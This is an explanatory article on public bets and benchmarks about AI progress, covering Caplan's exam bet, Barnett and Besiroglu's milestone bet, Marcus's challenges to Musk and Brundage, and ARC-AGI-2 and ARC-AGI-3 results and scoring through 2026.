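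The first exam suited a language model in one respect. Two of its six true-or-false questions asked what a particular economist had written, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. It averaged 5.25 out of 10 on the other four. If it had averaged the same on the two questions about economists, its total would have been 63.5, still just enough for an A.

GPT-4 did much worse on questions from another economics course. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a professor at the University of Rochester describes giving it nine questions from recent final exams in a course for second-year students. It scored 4 out of 90. GPT-4's success on Caplan's exams therefore settled the bet, which was only about those exams, but did not establish whether it was good at economics.

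Caplan admitted his surprise in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, writing that "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected perhaps a C in 2023 and a B three years later. But he didn't concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That is reasonable, since one A is much easier to get than five out of six. An AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would still lose the bet about 11% of the time, if its results were independent.

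He told the Guardian that he had rethought his view of GPT-4 and now expected larger economic effects, sooner. But he had previously expected very little effect, so even ten times as much might not be huge. He still thought that new technologies usually take longer than people expect to change the economy.

### Barnett and Besiroglu on short timelines

Nine months before he bet against Caplan, Barnett had taken the more skeptical side of another bet. In April 2022, a post on LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would be met by January 1, 2026. They also offered a version running until 2030 at different odds.

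They doubted that AGI was near but didn't claim that language models lacked some particular ability, so they weren't skeptics in the sense used here. Barnett expected AI to pass each of these tests well before it could transform the world. In *Updating my AI timelines*, written that December, he said he had never meant to become known as someone with long timelines.

The table gives the milestones, their status at the 2026 deadline, and Barnett's comments from a retrospective he added to the discussion before he conceded.

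| Milestone | Status on January 1, 2026 | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Uncertain, since developers usually report only the average | Guessing alone gives 25%, and scores were rising fast |
| A training run with more than 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of hardware | Depends on how one prices the hardware | The existing growth in computing would have been enough |
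| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, with one try at each | Uncertain | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 | It may have been easier than experts had said |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes at nearly human speed | Not met | He still thought this forecast was right |
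| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

The MATH and Olympiad results were enough for the other side to win. Reasoning models passed 90% on a standard sample of the MATH problems in 2024, and experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad. Neither milestone involving physical machines had been met.

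The bet had no single judge. For the Olympiad, Barnett and Besiroglu borrowed criteria from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If anyone disputed the dishwashing result, they would email the robot study's lead author to ask whether the robot qualified.

Only two people formally took the offer. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

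Within months, Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. After a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH in mid-2022, he downloaded the problems and found many of them simple. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions and on the hard examples bloggers tended to show. He also learned that the previous record, 6.9%, was set by a version of GPT-2, so the low score was weak evidence of what larger models could do.

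Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, before either had clearly lost. Barnett explained that he would very probably lose and that he could win only on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the early payment but kept the option of returning it if AI progress turned out to be slower after all. The concessions showed only that Barnett and Besiroglu had changed their minds, but later test results agreed with them.

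In his retrospective, Barnett said the bet was bad even for someone with long timelines, and that he was shocked by his poor reasoning about almost every milestone. But he mostly explained his mistakes by saying the tests had been easier than he thought. He changed his forecast for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his forecast for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

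A commenter argued that Barnett should have changed his view more, because if slow progress on the milestones would have counted against the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, fast progress should count for it. That reasoning is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the change should be. Barnett had always thought that AI could do well on all these benchmarks long before it reshaped the economy, so he changed his view only partly when models passed them.

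### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus, who had challenged Musk to a $100,000 bet in 2022 (Marcus 2022, in Fortune), offered to bet him $1 million at even odds against this prediction. In an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus told Musk that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million.

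Musk didn't respond, and his representatives didn't reply when The Wall Street Journal asked about the bet. According to Mind Matters, Marcus renewed the million-dollar offer that October after Musk said AI might be able to do anything a human can within a year or two.

The deadline passed at the end of 2025 without such an AI, so Marcus would have won. He had also listed the absence of AGI among his high-confidence forecasts for the year in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. The two men had never agreed on a test or a judge, but this would hardly have mattered because the claim was so broad. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. Marcus would therefore have needed only one example of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not, and he thought there might be millions.

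The result clearly contradicts Musk's forecast but only modestly supports Marcus's wider views, because someone could expect very rapid progress and still have taken Marcus's side. Marcus wrote that he wouldn't accept the bet in Musk's place.

Musk's silence is also hard to interpret. He may not have believed his own prediction, or he may have ignored a public challenge from a critic, as busy and famous people usually do. Negotiating over the terms and then withdrawing would have been better evidence about his beliefs.

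### What bets add to benchmarks

Unlike a benchmark score, a bet records what each side expected. Caplan could have dismissed GPT-4's A as unimportant if he hadn't already written that no AI would get such grades consistently by 2029. When Alexander claimed victory too soon in 2022, readers could show his mistake by comparing Imagen's pictures with the exact prompts in the agreed terms.

People who bet also lose something if they are wrong. The sums here were small for them, and the risk to their reputations was probably larger. Barnett worried that a loss would destroy his credibility, although a commenter told him that making the bet was to his credit. Even with something at stake, he didn't check the milestones carefully before he offered the bet, but it gave him a reason to look at the MATH problems once he seemed likely to lose. His account of what he found is more useful than the bet's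 result because it identifies weaknesses in the benchmarks.

Precise wording doesn't guarantee a meaningful result. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had met it. A single weak subject would make a model fail, however well it did in the other 56. Marcus's letter to Musk, by contrast, was too general. He tried to avoid that problem in his later bet with Miles Brundage by naming ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms.

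People also choose which bets to make, so a record of wins can mislead. If Caplan is right that 95% of dramatic claims about technology fail, and he bets against every one, he would have a 31% chance of winning 23 in a row without any skill at recognizing the exceptions. When Caplan announced the bet with Barnett, a reader similarly objected that someone who always predicts failure will usually be right but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

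A tally of only the accepted bets would make the skeptics look wrong every time, because it would leave out the bet that Musk never took and would have lost.

Nor do the odds reveal what either side believes. In the 2030 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500, so the bet was worth taking only if he thought he had more than a 75% chance of winning. Barnett needed only a 25% chance. He said when he made the bet that he would probably lose it. If he put his chances at 40%, say, his side would still gain $300 on average:

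0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300.

An observer who took Barnett's willingness to bet as a sign that he expected to win would have been mistaken.

Refusing a bet can be just as misleading. Several LessWrong commenters pointed out that someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept a bet that requires 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should consider them likely. He was surprised that so few people accepted, and another commenter wondered whether people believed what they said about short timelines. But even someone certain of winning the 2030 bet would have earned only 33% in nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year, and could have earned more from an ordinary investment.

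Caplan made a separate bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to wipe out humanity. Caplan paid him in advance, because Yudkowsky could not use winnings that arrived after humanity had died out. Yudkowsky has to pay him back if humanity still exists on January 1, 2030.

Published forecasts avoid some of these difficulties, because forecasters don't need to find an opponent or accept particular odds. In December 2024, the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence registered predictions about AI in 2025 through a survey whose organizers later published the outcomes. The predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue, an error that a bet on benchmarks alone would have missed.

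Forecasters who write and grade their own predictions can more easily be generous to themselves. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Some were specific, such as the one about AGI. Others, such as the prediction that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" generative AI, would have come true unless the problem had almost disappeared. An opponent with money at stake would probably have insisted that the prediction specify an error rate.

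## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize has released two harder benchmarks since o3's success on Chollet's first puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses puzzles of the same kind, and the best score rose from 3% to 95% in 16 months. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, and the best score rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months.

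### Harder puzzles

Chollet's team began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before o3 passed the original test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults the team wanted to fix. Brute-force search could solve many of the original puzzles. Contests had also reused the same 100 private puzzles for four years, and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave a small hint about which changes to a program helped, so programs could slowly become adapted to those puzzles.

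The new puzzles still use colored grids and a few examples, but each combines several ideas. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the colored shapes and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so it is nearly impossible to place the last object without working through all the others.

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, it means that every puzzle met this standard, not that anyone scored 100%. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimated average human performance at 53% or lower,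 assuming that nine or ten people had tried each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues give a range of two to ten people, so that estimate is probably too low.

The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize generally treats scores below 5% as noise. The brute-force program that won the 2020 contest scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so o3 led it by 1.4 points, compared with 36 points on ARC-AGI-1. Larger grids may explain some of o3's drop, since earlier models had trouble reading large grids even when the rule was easy.

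### Refinement loops

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with a score of 24% on the private puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Its small model relied on artificially generated puzzles and test-time training, as the best entries had in 2024. No team reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

In its review of the contest, ARC Prize (2025) named the refinement loop as the main advance of the year. In this loop, a model proposes a rule for a puzzle, either as a program or in plain English. The system checks the rule against the example grids to find wrong outputs, and the model revises the rule until it reproduces every example. Greenblatt's 2024 method included a similar correction step, but the newer systems built the whole search around it.

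A refinement loop written by the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize thinks reasoning models also refine their answers within their written reasoning, where they often recheck ideas. The extra reasoning isn't always necessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

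Within months, commercial models without an outside loop outscored Gemini 3 Pro with one. The table's early 2026 scores come from IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2*, and the later ones come from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner (private puzzles) | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
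| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Although o3 had scored only 3%, Deep Think later passed the human score of 66%, the first system in the table to do so. ARC Prize suspected that training had covered this type of puzzle by then.

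### Games without instructions

In both puzzle tests, the solver receives all the information at the start. ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether a player can find out what it needs to know. It has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys or green for "go". Language models receive the grid as text, along with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They are not told the rules or what counts as winning.

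In the game cd82, for example, the player sees a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. One key turns the container, and another dips it in paint. After a few tries, the player may notice that the direction the container faces determines which side gets the paint. The player also has to guess that the pattern in the corner is the target. The player can plan only after working out both, and the plan is to turn the container the right way, dip it, and repeat until the result matches the pattern.

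Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels build on what the player has learned. In the game ar25, for example, level 1 depends on mirrored movement, and in level 2 the player can also move the mirror line. *ARC-AGI-3* states that random play should not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries, except in tutorials.

### How ARC Prize scores the games

ARC Prize wanted to measure how quickly a player learns, so it counts moves. For each level that a model completes, the score is

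(*h* ÷ *a*)²,

where *h* is the human baseline, a number of moves taken from people who played the game for the first time, and *a* is the number of moves the model took. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Time spent thinking costs nothing.

Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, and the total score is the average over all games. Here is an invented five-level game in which the model gets stuck on the last level.

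| Level | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight | Contribution to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2/15 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% | 4/15 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The model finished four of the five levels but scored 24.5%. Even if it had matched the baseline on all four, it would have scored 66.7%.

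The 1% example fits the formula, but it could hardly occur in an official test. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many moves as a person would on a level. A model that needed 100 moves where a person needed 10 would be stopped after 50 moves and score zero for that level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is about 4%.

### Which human baseline

At launch, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of about ten players instead of a typical one, as critics complained. ARC Prize switched to the median player in April 2026, as it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, so its September statement that it used the median was correct.

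ARC Prize said it made the change partly because luck could affect scores. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice they had no way to judge, and the wrong one could make the lowest number of moves impossible to achieve. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient performance on one level could make up for a slightly weak one on another. The maximum score for a whole game is still 100%. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

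The median covers only people who completed the level, and many didn't. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) nevertheless summarized the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that each game was finished by at least two people, while the AI figure is an efficiency score.

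momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get a striking result. The criticism of the headline is fair. But there was a large gap between people and models on any measure. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the same formula, which is still about a hundred times the best models' scores at launch.

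### From 0.4% to 30%

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score at launch, 0.37%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 0.25%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored zero. R&D World later gave Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%, probably because of the change in scoring.

To find out why models did so badly, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from the next two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models usually noticed what a key did but failed to work out from that how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan and scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

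Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The pattern-matching claim predicts this kind of error, in which a model responds to a resemblance and ignores how the game behaves.

Models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves while misinterpreting what a click did. The mistake happened not to matter until level 2, where the model got stuck. It scored 2.04% for the game. Matching the human baseline on the first of the seven levels earns at most about 3.6%, so the model's score implies that the typical successful player needed about 28 moves, not far fewer than the model.

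Scores then rose quickly. On June 1, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record score of 1.5% for Opus 4.8, at a cost of about $10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9. Two weeks later, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic didn't explain the improvement.

### What the models could remember

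OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was oddly low for a model that had finished a full-length Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the official harness, software that deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and its brief comments on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

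The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. In a long game, a model would no longer have access to the record of its first experiments with the controls.

OpenAI changed two settings. One preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Neither setting gave the model any information about the games.

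This casts some doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5, which was that the model often had the right idea but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. A model that couldn't reread its own reasoning might well do that. Missing memory is a less plausible explanation for Opus 4.7's failures, because its usual mistake was to stick with a wrong theory.

ARC Prize had good reasons for keeping the harness simple. Early tests had shown that a specially built harness could hide a model's weaknesses. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness made by researchers at Duke University, but in another game it scored 0% either way. The researchers' own strategies had probably helped in the first game but not in the second. A common harness also means that every company's models are tested under the same conditions.

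The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer could use, if the company reported them and their cost. ARC Prize has since reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

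### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the semi-private games at six settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
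| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the difference between the harnesses is too large and consistent to be chance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with OpenAI's memory features on and reasoning set to "none", Astra still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. Preserved reasoning can hardly explain this gain, because there should have been little reasoning to preserve at that setting. Better access to earlier moves and observations is a more likely explanation.

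TNW's headline is misleading, though, because the Provider Adapter supplied memory but no strategy, and Astra still had to discover how each game worked. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played. The Standard result instead measures how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. Astra did not solve the games that way, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to do.

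TNW's stronger point is that a widely circulated comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. Astra's came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put the two figures side by side, with only a footnote on Astra's harness. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With preserved reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, though Sol's score is from the public games and Astra's is from the semi-private games.

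It isn't clear which of the two sets is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize says in its testing policy that they are harder. This uncertainty also makes it risky to compare Astra's 62.7% with the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average person on the public games.

The best run cost about $342 per game, if its cost covers the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra's runs also cost well over the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

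### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in how few moves they needed. After a trial contest in the summer of 2025, its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* described "a clear divide" between people and AI in how efficiently they turned information into a strategy. The contest's winner, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions in the hope of finding a winning combination. ARC Prize thought that even when an AI finished a game, it might need much more exploration than a person.

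Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, in the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting. ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation had held for brute-force methods but not for the best models. These now come closer to an all-or-nothing pattern, either failing to work out a level or completing it about as efficiently as a person.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes SARBLOH, an agent that fits the same pattern even though it scored far below Astra. SARBLOH completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. On those levels, it typically needed 77% as many moves as the human baseline, and it matched or beat the baseline on two-thirds of them. It lost points mainly by failing to solve levels rather than by using too many moves.

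ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to play fast but none to save moves. Trying a move may take less time than thinking it through. Astra could reason at length before each move without affecting its score. It needed less trial and error than the testers did, but they might have used fewer moves if they had tried to. The result still refutes the prediction that AI would need many more moves than people.

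Astra kept notes on the games in its own compressed notation, recording objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn number, the player's location, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. In a game with extending colored parts, Astra wrote plans such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 10 and 8 are colors and the other numbers are lengths. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes this way, but less precisely.

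ARC Prize calls these notes compact world models. They do much of what LeCun wants from a world model, though the system he has in mind learns to predict in a different way. The notes don't show how Astra worked out the rules, because much of its reasoning is hidden.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote software to find a route, then added combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols. Finally, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes this performance to the model and its tools together.

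### Results since September

ARC Prize's list for the following weeks shows several models from three companies scoring close to the maximum. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% | 96.4% |
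| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 games still separate the strongest models from weaker ones, but no longer from each other. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved more than four-fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored less than 3% on the games. The ability to solve the puzzles is evidently not enough for the games, at least in the harness that ARC Prize used for this model.

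Some older models might also have done better with more memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in a general-purpose harness, compared with 30.2% in ARC Prize's test. Strands Agents makes the harness and presumably used the public games, whose solutions are available online. The result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests of Astra, but it suggests that the July scores understated what models could already do.

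### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

*ARC-AGI-3* defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency, on average, across private games new to the system. Astra met that standard on the semi-private games, at least with its own memory features. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not AGI, noting that it had said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. Each game has a small set of actions and a fixed goal to discover, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A person starting a business or a research project has to deal with chance and with other people, and often has to decide what is worth achieving. A system could be excellent at finding hidden rules and still be poor at handling these difficulties.

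ARC Prize's definition of AGI is also broader than any one test, since it covers every skill a person can acquire. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a low ARC-AGI score could count against a system being AGI, but no score could establish that it is, because skeptics might still be able to create another test that it fails. This is consistent with what ARC Prize said beforehand.

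For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, which has no fixed goal, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. Neither has an obvious human baseline like the ten members of the public who tried each game, since few people could improve an AI system.

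## Gary Marcus's lists of tasks, 2022 to December 2026

Gary Marcus's lists cover a much wider variety of tasks than ARC-AGI-3. Learning an unfamiliar game is one of ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Others include writing legal briefs and screenplays and making scientific discoveries. The bet runs until the end of 2027 and remains open, but mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 are directly relevant to two of the tasks.

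### Five tasks for 2029

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. He took AGI to mean intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. To make this testable, he adapted a list that he and Ernest Davis had just written for a forecasting site. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do the following:

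1. Watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
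5. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do three of the five. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, because three separate programs would not count as general intelligence. This made the challenge harder, but nobody had accepted the original terms, so he wasn't changing an agreement.

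*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how other experts added to the stake until it reached half a million dollars, but Musk didn't reply. Some people who believed in AGI also liked the challenge. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was happy with Marcus's definition, and Ben Goertzel, who had worked on AGI for decades, thought passing the tests would signify real progress.

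### The terms of the bet with Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage published a longer list and agreed to bet on it. The list includes four of the five tasks from 2022. They left out the cooking task and everything else that involves physical action, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

| | Task | On the 2022 list |
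|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Yes, in a shorter form |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Yes |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | No |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world | No |
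| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Yes |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | No |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | No |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | No |
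| 10 | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Yes |

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% confident to take Brundage's side. Both men say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

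A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone and can take months, so the result may not come until well into 2028. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

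Because the tasks only have to be "feasible", the judges can count one even if nobody has built a system for it, for example because there is no money in it. In early September, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He will not automatically win if that is still true when the bet ends.

### Films, novels and obituaries

The film has to be new, and the AI may not read reviews of it first. Otherwise a model could answer most questions from summaries in its training data. Google's Gemini models could already take in more than an hour of video when Marcus and Brundage made the bet, so the harder part is showing that a model follows a plot twist or a joke as well as an ordinary viewer does. A convincing test would use films on the day they open and ask the same questions of people who had just seen them.

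Viewers don't always agree about a film, however. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's announcement described a holiday argument over how much of a Nazi sympathizer Baroness Schraeder is meant to be in *The Sound of Music*. Some of those arguing had seen the film more than five times. Marcus replied that he wouldn't expect a machine to resolve what the filmmakers had left ambiguous, and that a great answer would set out the considerations on each side. He isn't a judge, so his reply is only a guide to what he had in mind.

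A novel is easier to test because it is text, and current models can process a typical one in a single prompt. But a model could answer many questions by relying on the conventions of the genre. Another commenter suggested giving an AI a new murder mystery and asking who did it and how. If the author had broken the genre's conventions, this test would expose a model that relied on them, but it requires more than the task does, since many attentive readers don't guess the murderer either.

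For the biographies and obituaries, a later amendment requires the length and quality of obituaries in The New York Times. The original wording more naturally means that the AI may use reliable sources but must not add claims they don't support, though one reader thought it might forbid the use of sources. An editor can check line by line whether the sources support the claims, but whether the writing is "engaging" is a matter of taste. Times obituaries also often draw on interviews with family and colleagues, and the terms don't specify whether an AI would have to conduct its own.

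Marcus and Brundage thought ordinary adults could do these tasks, and current models probably can too. There is less direct evidence about these tasks than about much harder mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without help, while testing whether a model laughs in the right places requires recruiting an audience.

### Unfamiliar video games

GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 using its own memory features, which is strong evidence that it can do most of the video game task. The whole run cost less than $20,000, far below the bet's cost limit.

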